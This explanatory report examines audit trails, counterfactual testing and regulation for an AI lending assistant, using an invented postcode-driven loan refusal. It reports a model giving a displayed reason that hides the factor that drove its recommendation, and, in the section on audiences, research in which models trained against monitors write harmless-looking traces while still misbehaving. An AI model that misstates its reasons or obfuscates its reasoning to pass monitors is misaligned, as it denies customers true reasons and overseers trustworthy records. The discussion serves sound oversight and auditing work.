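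These problems don't affect what the bank has already stored. Mahale distinguishes between records that let someone recover the steps and their order, and records that also let someone change a step and rerun the rest. Mahale thinks most existing logging products achieve the first kind. After the model is gone, the bank can still prove what its assistant recommended, but it can no longer investigate why the assistant recommended it.

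### Twenty runs of each version

Suppose the provider still offers "lend-assist-0115". The auditor runs the unchanged case 20 times, using the stored instructions, settings, policy and credit file. The auditor then changes only the postcode and runs it 20 more times. Finally, the auditor restores the postcode and changes the time in the job from seven months to three years. These results are also invented.

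| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 |
| Different postcode | 2 |
| Three years in the job | 18 |

The display gave the short employment history as the reason. If that had been the deciding factor, a longer history should have turned most of the refusals into approvals, but it turned only two. If employment history made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one for the postcode less than once in a hundred million attempts.

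In the postcode runs, the customer still had only seven months in the job, but the assistant recommended approval 18 times out of 20. A short employment history was therefore seldom enough for a refusal when the postcode was different. The tests indicate that, for this application and this version of the model, the recommendation depended heavily on the postcode, and the displayed reason was at most a minor one. The bank should not have given short employment as the only reason in its letter.

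Several things remain unproved. The auditor tried only one replacement postcode, which may belong to an unusually favoured district, so the next step is to try several. If the street name no longer matched the postcode, that mismatch alone could have affected the result. The auditor also hasn't changed the debts or the income. And 20 refusals out of 20 don't prove that the assistant always refuses this application, because an assistant that refused it 86% of the time would still refuse all 20 times in about one such test out of 20.

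The tests show how this version of the model tends to behave. The refusal was a single run that very probably followed the same pattern, but nobody can repeat it exactly. The tests also don't show why the postcode mattered. The auditor can look for part of the reason in the stored instructions and policy. If neither mentions districts, the association probably came from the model's training. Whether the bank broke the law depends on what the postcode stands in for, such as ethnicity, and on how the bank treats other customers.

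Only the provider can open the encrypted block to find out whether the postcode was missing from the trace or only from the summary. The four seconds suggest that the officer added no judgement of their own, but the officer may have studied a paper copy of the application beforehand, so someone has to ask them.

### When several agents share the work

An *agent* is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools. Suppose the bank replaces its assistant with three agents. The first collects the customer's documents and writes notes, the second turns the notes into a risk assessment, and the third recommends a decision. The first notes that the customer lives in a district with many defaults. The second condenses this to "elevated risk profile". The third recommends refusal because of the elevated risk profile.

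The third agent never received the postcode, so its trace could be complete and faithful without mentioning the postcode. An investigator who had only the last agent's record would find nothing wrong, so the bank has to store what each agent passed to the next.

Mahale asks for a record of each step's type, its place in the sequence, an identifier for the whole job and the identifier of the step whose output it used. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for each agent's name and version. These fields are fairly new. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that older formats covered web requests and database queries but had no fields for agent calls.

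Timestamps alone can't show how steps are linked, because the same agents may be working on fifty applications at once. Investigators of computer break-ins have the same difficulty. *When is logging sufficient* (2025) finds that conventional logs don't record which event caused which, and proposes passing a tracking number from one program to the next. The prototype added little to the computer's workload, but log size remained a problem. The bank could similarly pass the loan application's number from one agent to the next.

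The record should also identify the person for whom an agent acted. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a NIST design principle under which one can trace a security-relevant action to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken". So when the first agent requests a credit file, the log should name the officer and the application as well as the agent.

If another company runs the second agent, the bank may have records of only the beginning and end of the sequence. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes decision provenance, an approach from Singh, Cobbe and Norval that follows data as it moves between systems and organisations. Ojewale and colleagues likewise want an audit trail to remain usable when each party has only part of the information. Mahale suggests that either one company must answer for the whole sequence, or all of them must log a shared identifier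 and document who holds which part. The AI Act does not ensure this, because it requires each company to keep only the logs under its own control.

### Which agent made the difference?

Even with the whole sequence recorded, the step that mattered can be hard to find. Mahale shows why with an artificial chain of four steps that each produce a 0 or a 1. The second step is a search. The fourth acts on the search result, copying it nine times in ten and reversing it otherwise. The outcome is the average of those two steps' values, and the first and third steps have no effect on anything.

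Suppose the search and the action in a run both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. An investigator repeats the search and reruns the later steps with fresh random choices. The outcome now averages 0.5, a drop of 0.5. The investigator then repeats the useless first step instead and reruns everything after it. The outcome again averages 0.5, because the search has also run again. Judged by the drop from the original outcome, the useless step appears as important as the search.

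One solution is to reuse the original random choices in every later step, so that only the consequences of the change can alter the outcome. Useless steps then have an effect of exactly zero, but a step that mattered can also show zero. In about one run in ten, the action reversed the search. Changing the search from 1 to 0 then changes the action from 0 to 1, and the average of the two stays at 0.5, so the search appears to have had no effect even though half of the outcome came directly from it. Investigators need a record of the random choices to recognise these cases. Mahale observes that designers can provide for this with no overhead, but that nobody can add it afterwards.

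Reusing random choices also becomes less effective once the agents' texts differ, because the same random number can select a different token when the probabilities change. In Mahale's calculations with artificial probabilities, two moderately different versions chose the same token 63% of the time with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but only 0.4% of the time with a vocabulary of 100,000, which is closer to a real model's. With a better method, they chose the same token 82% of the time at both vocabulary sizes, but that method works only if the record includes the probabilities for each choice, the specification's most demanding item to record. Mahale has not tried the specification on a working system, and no provider has tried to follow it.

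The bank can learn much of what it needs from fewer records. It can change the postcode at the start, run all three agents 20 times and compare the results with 20 unchanged runs, which measures the postcode's total effect. To find out how the effect reached the recommendation, it can give the third agent the stored risk assessment with the words "elevated risk profile" removed. The only record this test needs is the text each agent passed on.

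The auditor should also state whether the answer identifies the step at which the outcome became inevitable or the step whose own output made the most difference. Mahale compared a rule for finding each, and the two rules selected different steps in 52 of 60 simulated runs. In the bank's chain, the first rule might point to the agent that recommended refusal and the second to the agent that wrote the note about the district.

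### When the officer overrides the recommendation

Suppose the officer reads the recommendation, disagrees and approves the loan. The record must keep both the assistant's recommendation to refuse and the officer's approval. If the bank's software changes "refuse" to "approve", an auditor will count the case as one the assistant got right. The override should be a new entry with its own time, the officer's identity and authority, the documents they opened and their reason.

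The officer's reason is also an assertion, and an officer who approves a friend's loan will not write that down. But the record can include observed facts to compare the reason with. If the officer writes that they based the decision on recent payslips, the log should show that they opened the payslips before deciding. Recording the officer's first view before they see the recommendation also helps the bank tell whether the assistant changed their mind.

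An override can also be less visible. The officer might add the note "customer has since supplied payslips" and ask the assistant again, and it might then recommend approval. The bank should keep both runs and the note. If it kept only the second run, the assistant would seem to have recommended approval from the start, and a reviewer couldn't tell whether the officer had supplied missing evidence or kept rewording the request until the answer changed.

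*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* extends the record to what happened after the decision, including how the organisation told the person and what later quality checks found. For an override, the bank would also record whether the customer repaid. It can't learn this about customers it refused, so repayment data will reveal more about mistaken approvals than about mistaken refusals.

The bank can't rerun the officer's decision with one detail changed, as it can with the model. Tests can show that another postcode would have changed the model's recommendation, but the officer might have refused the loan anyway. The bank can instead look for patterns across cases. If officers overturn 30% of refusals in one district and 5% in another, for applicants with similar finances, the bank has found a problem that testing the model would not reveal.

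## Who should be able to read the record, and what does access cost?

A reviewer can find such a pattern only if someone kept the records and the reviewer has access to them. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), Jankov and Piernot argue that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the retrieved documents, the thresholds or any later processing that shaped the result. Different suppliers may hold the missing information.

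EU law sensibly requires the deployer to explain a decision, because only the deployer has the context to understand what part the system played in it, as an article from Cutter points out. A bank, for example, knows how its officer handled a case, but it can't read the model's reasoning.

### Contracts, escrow and regulators

The bank could close part of this gap when it buys the model. A contract could require the provider to report the exact version behind each reply, keep that version running until the time for complaints has passed, and keep the traces just as long. The AI Act gives the bank some leverage, but only to get what it needs to comply with the Act. A small bank may still have to accept the provider's standard terms. The loan customer, who didn't sign the contract, usually can't enforce it.

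*Escrow* means leaving something with a neutral third party, who releases it under agreed conditions. Software buyers have long used it for source code, in case the supplier goes out of business. For a trace, the provider could lock the readable text with a new key, give the locked copy to the bank and split the key between two outsiders. As a toy example, suppose the key is 47. The provider gives an escrow company a random number, 81, and gives a regulator 66. The two numbers add up to 147, and the last two digits are the key. Neither outsider can learn anything about the key alone, because the other's number could be anything from 0 to 99.

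This arrangement prevents the provider from refusing to open the trace later and the bank from reading it without permission. Someone still has to decide which complaints justify opening it. The trace alone isn't enough to rerun the case. For that, the provider would have to deposit the model's parameters, which are among its most valuable assets, or agree to run tests for the auditor.

Regulators can use their legal powers to demand records without anyone's agreement. But a regulator who opens a case six months after a loan refusal may find that the provider has deleted the trace. Regulators also can't examine every refusal, so most customers would benefit only indirectly, from the samples regulators check.

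The three arrangements work better together. A contract or law can require the provider to keep the trace, escrow can prevent either company from controlling it, and a regulator can decide when to open it. Retention matters most because a deleted trace can't be disclosed.

### What each reader should see

Giving everyone the whole record would serve most readers badly. The officer has little time, and experiments with reasoning displays give no reason to expect that forty more sentences would help the officer catch a bad recommendation. The customer needs a reason that someone has tested. The record may also contain facts about a spouse or a guarantor, which the customer may have no right to see.

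| Reader | What they should see | What they can normally do without |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | The recommendation, with links to the entries behind each claim | The full trace |
| Customer | Their data as the model received it, the tested reasons, and the parts played by the assistant and the officer | Other people's data |
| Bank's auditor | Everything the bank holds, across many cases | Names, where a code will do |
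| Regulator | The same, plus the provider's traces, version history and test results | Records of customers outside the inquiry |
| Court | Whatever bears on the dispute, under a confidentiality order if necessary | Unrelated customers' records |
| Provider | Technical errors and the details of failed cases | The customer's identity |

The customer has the most at stake but sees less of the record than the people who might be at fault. This arrangement is fair only if someone independent can see the rest and act on the customer's complaint. The customer may have a right to a copy of the trace as personal data, and the bank shouldn't treat the table as permission to refuse a request for it.

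Access can also depend on the stage of a complaint. An auditor might start with coded records, find that refusals cluster in one district, and only then ask for the traces of fifty applicants. The system should log each request, as hospitals do when staff open a patient's file, so the customer can later see who read the trace and why.

### Private facts in the trace

Suppose the customer's bank statements show payments to a clinic and a month without wages. The model might write, "The customer may be seriously ill, which could affect repayment." The customer never told the bank about an illness and may not have one, but if the bank stores the trace, it now holds a guess about the customer's health.

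*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether models reveal sensitive conclusions when they combine harmless-looking fragments of information. The models' answers revealed such conclusions in 89.4% of cases with reasoning off and 81.4% with it on. But some conclusions left out of the answer appeared in the reasoning trace. A bank that checks only the answers for private information would miss those.

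Telling the model to keep private details out of its reasoning doesn't work well. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave models invented personal profiles with 26 facts each, such as age and health conditions, and asked whether to share a particular fact for a task such as booking a restaurant. They told the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real details. Across eight reasoning models, 19% to 78% of traces contained private data anyway. Seven of the eight used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer.

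Longer reasoning made the conflict worse. When Green and colleagues raised the reasoning budget of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the models protected private data better in their answers, by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by about 12 points. Forcibly removing the details from the traces made the models less useful because they had been using them to reason. A lending model, for example, can hardly assess seven months of employment without writing the figure down.

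More recent models have the same problem. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tried to make several open-weight models reveal protected records. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of replies exposed protected information only in the reasoning. Telling the models not to repeat personal data made no significant difference. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a search for the original wording could miss them.

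Showing a summary instead of the full reasoning can still expose secrets. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that one of Google's Gemini models almost never revealed a secret password in its answers, but often revealed it in its reasoning summaries. Encrypting the reasoning doesn't fully protect it either. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords, from 315,320 hidden reasoning blocks that developers had published in their logs. That is roughly one item per 570 blocks, but a bank may produce millions of blocks.

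### How long is long enough?

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Audit trails create pressure to keep more. A bank can't know when it refuses a customer whether that customer will complain, so it might have to keep 100,000 traces to answer 200 complaints.

One compromise is to keep full traces only for refusals. This saves space and protects approved customers, but it weakens checks for discrimination, which compare refused applicants with similar people the bank accepted. The bank could instead keep structured fields, such as the inputs and the recommendation, for everyone, and full traces for refusals and a random sample of approvals. It could delete the traces when the time for complaints ends. A split key makes deletion easier to enforce, because destroying one of its two numbers makes every locked copy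 unreadable.

Customers can also ask for *erasure*, the deletion of their data. The GDPR makes exceptions for data that an organisation must keep by law or that is needed for a legal claim. A customer who wants the guess about illness gone may be asking the bank to delete the best lead in their own case. A better option is the GDPR right to have the data restricted, so that the bank keeps it for the claim but stops using it for anything else. If the guess was wrong, the bank should add a correction and leave the original sentence in the record, since the model may have relied on it.

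### What happened to the ChatGPT logs

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's past replies as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and set aside output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, report that the order covered data that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that people had a right to erase under privacy laws.

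The order concerned conversations in general, and the dispute was not about reasoning traces. But according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it covered business customers who used the API as well as most ChatGPT subscribers. A bank that had told its customers their data would be deleted within 30 days could have been unable to keep that promise because of a lawsuit between two other companies.

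In October 2025, the court approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, but the agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the remaining data.

In January 2026, a district judge upheld orders for OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chat logs and rejected its argument that this would invade users' privacy, as the ABA Journal reported in *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Judge Wang ordered the company to hand over another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Her order, which the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes, required the two sides to agree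 on a way to remove identifying details before the handover.

The dispute over evidence continued in July, when the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had misdescribed collections of logs that were already searchable and stripped of identities. OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting in early November for a ruling on the main copyright questions.

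Maatman and colleagues conclude that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law as a sufficient excuse for deleting evidence. They advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for one user, region or product. The bank could then keep the traces of the twelve customers in a lawsuit and let the rest expire.

### A motive to keep less

The order didn't affect OpenAI's business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had stored nothing of theirs that it could preserve. That gives a bank's lawyers a reason to prefer zero data retention.

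A bank has more reason to worry about reasoning traces than about most records. A sentence such as "the customer lives in a district with many defaults" would look terrible in court, even if tests later showed that it had no effect on the recommendation. The bank would have to explain away words that no employee wrote. If the law doesn't require the bank to keep the trace, its lawyers may well advise against saving it.

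Existing penalties only partly correct this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order a defendant to produce evidence, including logs. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. This could help a patient injured by a diagnostic assistant, but not a customer refused a loan, because the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data. The disclosure rule also applies only to evidence that the defendant has, so it doesn't cover a trace the company never saved.

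That changes when the law requires the record. Under the same directive, a product that lacks the logging that other laws demand can also be presumed defective. A duty to keep certain fields would have a similar effect on banks, because a missing record would be a breach in itself. The duty would also protect more careful banks, which now create evidence against themselves that careless competitors don't have.

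### Copying a model from its traces

Providers have a stronger reason than embarrassment to withhold traces, because competitors may try to use them to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese AI companies to copy the abilities of its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. One of the companies tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar campaign against the company's models in 2026.

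O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports an OpenAI experiment in which models trained on exact traces of coding and security work did better than models trained on summaries. OpenAI therefore presents keeping traces secret as a safety measure as well as a commercial one, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards.

It is less certain how much protection secrecy gives. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its newer defences cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that copiers could gain about as much from what providers already release as from the full hidden traces, once they trained their models further.

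O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it for traceability, and that a trace is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. This is a good argument for letting the customer's auditor read traces, but a weaker one for sending every trace to every customer, because someone who wants to copy the model can easily become a customer too.

Copying a model takes far more traces than investigating a complaint, which suggests a way to separate the two. The copying campaigns that Anthropic describes needed millions of exchanges. An investigator with a few hundred disputed refusals needs a few hundred traces, and could read them on the provider's premises or under a confidentiality agreement. The risk of copying justifies limits on how many traces leave the provider and who receives them, but it doesn't justify refusing an investigator who asks for a trace. The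 Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in Dun & Bradstreet.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, propose rewriting each trace so that people keep the information but models trained on it learn less. One model scored 46.9% on a mathematics test after training on the rewritten traces and 54.2% after training on the originals. This is a modest obstacle to copying, and Javaheri and colleagues' results raise doubts about whether it would survive further training. A rewritten trace might give an officer more information than a summary does, but an investigator would still need the original to check that nothing was lost.

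### What an audience does to the trace

Access may also change what the traces contain. Suppose customers could see every trace and complained whenever one mentioned their district. The provider might then train the model to produce traces that nobody complains about. The easiest way for the model to do that is to stop mentioning districts, but it could still use them, and the investigator would have lost a lead.

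In one experiment, a model learned to write harmless-looking traces while still misbehaving. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarises similar results. MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor made its traces less useful for monitoring, even after accounting for changes in accuracy.

Later work suggests that the pressure needn't be deliberate. According to *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), traces can become less informative when developers reward only task success, and deteriorate further when developers also reward traces that satisfy a monitor. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found in 2026 that training on outputs alone can also make traces less informative, and that this effect can spread to other tasks. The damage may be partly reversible, since *Monitorability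 Is Trainable* (2026) reports recovering some of the lost information through further training. That experiment, like much of this research, used a small model on programming problems. It is unclear how much information the traces of commercial models have lost in the same way.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training traces to "look nice", other things being equal. It declines to recommend publishing traces because public readers would pressure developers to tidy the text. The Forum's members also have commercial reasons to withhold traces, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

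The pressure that access puts on a provider depends on who reads the traces. A bank's auditor who reads them in confidence creates much less pressure than a million customers would. But a regulator could still create pressure by fining companies for what their traces contain. A provider that expects a fine each time a trace mentions a district has a strong reason to train the model not to mention it. The regulator would do better to treat the mention as a lead, test whether the district changed the recommendation, and base any penalty on the result.

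### Showing users a separate text

Developers could leave the trace alone and have a second model write a short, readable text for the officer. They could train that second model to be clear and polite without grading the first model's reasoning. The trace would go into restricted storage for auditors and investigators. Providers already supply similar summaries, but here someone outside the provider could read the original.

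One objection is that the officer and the customer would then not see the record itself. The bank could show them a respectable paragraph about employment while the trace discussed the customer's district. To a customer who already distrusts the bank, a separate text for outsiders sounds like what an audit trail should prevent.

The raw trace isn't a reliable account of the decision either, and training it for readers would make it less reliable without making the difference visible. If the raw trace and the displayed text are separate, a reviewer can at least compare them. The product should label the displayed text as a summary, and the bank should store it with the trace or the trace's fingerprint. An auditor could then draw 200 refusals at random and count how often the summary omitted a factor covered at length in the trace. The bank should base its letter to the customer on reasons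 that someone has tested, not on either text.

This reply works only if the auditor can open the traces. Until someone outside the provider can open the trace from the loan refusal, the customer has good reason to object.

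## What kinds of rule have been proposed, and how could compliance be tested?

A rule that opened the trace to outsiders would partly answer that objection. Other rules would focus instead on the records around the trace, the claims a company makes about its display, the kind of model it uses, or the results of its decisions.

### Disclose the traces, or treat them as unverified

*Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) argues that access to reasoning traces should depend on who is asking. (This is not the Chen whose team ran the best-known hint test.) Academic researchers would get raw traces, businesses would get restricted access under licence, and the public would get a short step-by-step account. In one of the paper's examples, a hiring tool's trace shows that it favours certain groups, so someone can correct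 it. Traces would also help engineers find the step at which a system went wrong.

A trace can reveal bias only if the model wrote it down. Chen and colleagues accept that traces can mislead, and would put a bold warning on every public one, telling people not to rely on it for medical, financial or legal decisions without a qualified expert. They would also have developers flag "ambiguous or biased logic for revision" in the public version. A sentence about the customer's district is the kind of sentence developers would flag, but it might be the customer's best evidence. Researchers could still read the original with personal details removed, so they might find a pattern across applicants but be unable to investigate this refusal.

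A second approach requires event logs and treats the reasoning text as an unverified statement. It fits the work of Cobbe, Lee and Singh on reviewable decisions, and that of Ojewale and colleagues on audit trails. Companies could comply before researchers agree on how to measure faithfulness. But a log doesn't give the customer a reason, and a hurried officer may ignore an "unverified" label. Supporters can reply that the log contains what a reviewer needs to rerun the case and find a tested reason, but they have a weaker answer to the problem of ignored labels.

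### Call it an explanation only after testing

Barez and colleagues propose standards of practice rather than a law. They want people to stop treating a trace as sufficient evidence of how a model works, to test it rigorously, and to report the results beside any claim that rests on it. They argue that in critical fields, a trace used as an explanation should always come with such tests. A regulator could turn this into a rule about claims. The bank could show its officers any text, but it could not call the text an explanation, or use it to meet a duty to give reasons, until it had passed the tests.

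Some researchers object that an explanation can be useful without being true. A model might reach a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explain it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still check the diagnosis against the textbook. Barez and colleagues reply that people trust such text too much, and that it can hide systematic errors that appear only when someone examines the actual computation. The rule is compatible with both views, since the doctor could still read the text if it were labeled as something else.

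Nobody has settled what the tests should be. Barez and colleagues leave open which tests to run and what guarantees to demand, and Young's three scoring methods gave conflicting results on the same traces. Faithfulness may also vary from task to task, so a good result in mathematics doesn't establish faithfulness in lending. A regulator can avoid part of this dispute by testing whether the reasons in the display change the recommendation, which doesn't require scoring the wording of a trace.

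### Require a model that people can understand

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) summarises her argument that an explanation added afterwards only approximates the original model, so it must be wrong somewhere. If it were never wrong, it could replace the model. Rudin also called it a myth that simple models are less accurate, particularly for structured data such as income, debts and months in a job.

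*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), which Rudin co-wrote, explains why complicated models have less of an advantage than people expect in lending, health care and criminal justice, where outcomes are noisy. If two customers with identical files take out the same loan and one falls ill and defaults, no model could have predicted the difference from their files.

Later work found an interpretable model slightly less accurate than an opaque one. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared models by their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. The opaque model scored 0.917. The interpretable one, which adds up a separate curve for each factor, scored 0.900, so it would rank about 17 more pairs wrongly in every 1,000. A predictor built from explanations of the opaque model scored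 0.895. The paper concludes that an accurate opaque model with explanations shows nearly as much as the interpretable model would have. That is a fair defence of explanations across many cases, but explanations that do well on average can still give the wrong reason for a particular refusal.

*Transparent AI* (2025) predicts a larger gap for data with many variables and complex relationships, but suggests that some loss of performance may be worth accepting in loan approval. Language models are an extreme case. Researchers have built some whose inner workings are easier to follow, but Barez and colleagues report that these perform worse and would have to be much larger to match ordinary models, which is currently impractical.

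Rudin's rule would therefore stop a language model from recommending refusals, but the bank could still use one for other work, such as copying the customer's income, debts and months of employment into set fields. An officer could check the fields against the documents, and a fixed formula could then produce the score and serve as its explanation. This works only if the fields contain facts that the officer can check. If one of them were the model's own rating of the customer's "stability", nobody could tell what it was based on.

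*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) raises a different objection, that people can understand a model and still lack help with their decision. An interpretable model offers one recommendation and leaves the person to work out the alternatives. This is a problem for a doctor choosing between diagnoses, but less of one in lending, where the bank has to give the customer the reason for a refusal.

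### Regulate the results

The remaining approach leaves the display to the designer and holds the company responsible for what happens to people. Its supporters can point out that a wrong refusal does more harm than a clumsy paragraph in the display, and that detailed display rules would soon become outdated. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, takes a similar view of risk. Its framework for examiners suggests that controls should increase with the consequences of a failure, not with the sophistication of the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

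Results take time to collect, though, and some can never be known, such as whether a refused customer would have repaid. A lender with good overall figures can also send a customer a letter that gives the wrong reason for a refusal, and the law often entitles the customer to a true one. Regulators could treat the display's effect on officers as a result and measure it. That would protect customers from careless officers, but customers still wouldn't learn why the assistant recommended refusal.

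The five approaches are compatible, so a regulator could combine several. Any rule that depends on the display being true needs a way to check its accuracy.

### What would the test involve?

Suppose a regulator lets the bank present its display as the reasons for a recommendation only if the display passes a test. The bank first needs test cases that resemble its real work, such as 300 past applications drawn at random, including the incomplete and confusing ones. It should choose the cases before the first run and keep them from the provider, who could otherwise tune the model to them.

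The tester then changes something in each application that the display doesn't mention, such as the postcode. If the recommendation changes, the display left out a factor that mattered. In a separate test, the tester changes all the stated reasons at once, so that none of them counts against the customer. If the assistant still recommends refusal, something unstated was enough for a refusal. Changing the stated reasons one at a time can mislead, because a short employment history and large debts might each be enough for a refusal, so changing only one would leave the recommendation the same.

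The model's answers vary between runs, so each version of an application must be run repeatedly. Testing 300 applications, each in its original form and five altered versions, with 20 runs per version, takes 36,000 runs. At 24 seconds each, as in the invented record of the refusal, the runs would take ten days one after another and much less in parallel.

So many comparisons also produce false alarms. If the tester counts as a failure any difference that chance would produce one time in twenty, 1,500 comparisons could yield about 75 failures even if the display has no faults. The tester should repeat each suspicious comparison with fresh runs and count a failure only if a clear difference appears again.

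The test itself needs checking too. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports a fault in its software that was caught during development. The safeguard against that fault is now to apply an explanation tool to a model whose output is known to rise with one factor, and confirm that the tool gives that factor a positive weight. The bank could similarly build a dummy assistant that refuses everyone from one postcode but always blames their employment history, and confirm that the dummy fails the test.

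Someone also has to compare the summary with the trace. For each application, a reader lists the factors that count for or against the customer in the trace, then checks whether the summary includes them. Two people should do this separately, from written instructions. A summary can be a fair account of a misleading trace, so this check doesn't replace the counterfactual changes.

The bank then publishes the error rate, along with the number of cases, the definition of a failure, the version tested and the results for different groups of customers. Without those details, nobody could compare its figure with another bank's.

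### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the display gives a false account in a share *p* of cases. The chance of finding no failures in *n* independent cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A display that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure, and a display that fails more often has a smaller chance. If a display passes all 300 cases, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For any test without failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

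A tester who wants to allow for a few failures needs a larger sample:

| Failures found | Cases needed to put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the row before testing begins. One failure in a planned test of 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. Adding cases until the figure improves, or running new tests until one succeeds, would make the stated confidence false. A display that fails 1% of the time has about an even chance of passing at least one of 14 separate tests, so the bank should report every attempt.

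The independence of the runs matters as much as their number. Running each of 15 applications 20 times gives 300 runs but only 15 independent cases, so finding no failures would put the failure rate below only about 18%. The result is also weaker within a small group. If 30 of the 300 applicants live in one district, finding no failures still leaves open a failure rate of up to 9.5% in that district. A bank that wants the 1% assurance for each district needs about 300 cases from each.

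The calculation also covers only the failures that the test can detect. If the test misses half of them, the limit doubles to about 2%. Even 1% may be too high, because a bank that refuses 20,000 people a year could send false reasons to 200 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 cases without a failure.

A pass applies only to the kinds of case in the sample and the version tested. If the bank drew its sample from salaried customers and then starts lending to the self-employed, the result doesn't cover them. A new version of the model may treat an address differently even if it predicts defaults equally well. New instructions, a new lending policy or a change to the summarising model can also make the display less accurate, so the bank should repeat the test after any of these changes. Reusing some old cases helps the bank compare versions, but it should add new ones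 in case the developers have tuned the model to the old set.

### What bank regulators already expect

Banks already do something much like this, called *model validation*, in which they check whether a statistical model performs as expected and where its limits lie. For years, the main US guidance was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve announced the letter's replacement, issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, on 17 April in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect the new text to matter most to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets.

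The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes much of what a display test would need. Under the guidance, banks generally validate a model before its first use. If they urgently need to use it before validating it, sound practice is to tell the people involved about its limitations and to restrict its use or watch it more closely. Banks also compare the model's outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. They need "effective challenge", which is criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. A bank that buys a model should still have it validated, by its own staff or by outsiders, even if the vendor withholds the code and data.

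The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance covers a conventional statistical credit model but not the bank's lending assistant, which is harder to check. For systems like the assistant, the bank has to choose suitable controls itself. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that this left bankers to sort out many concerns alone. At the time, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of such systems.

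The OCC's framework for examiners followed on 4 November. It applies more to generative and agentic systems, which it includes under the name "Super Intelligence", now the US government's term for AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may assess each use before deployment and after material changes, and may adapt its validation to models that give varying answers or that a vendor keeps updating. The law firm notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards. An American bank can therefore expect an examiner to ask how it tested its assistant, but neither document requires it to pass a test.

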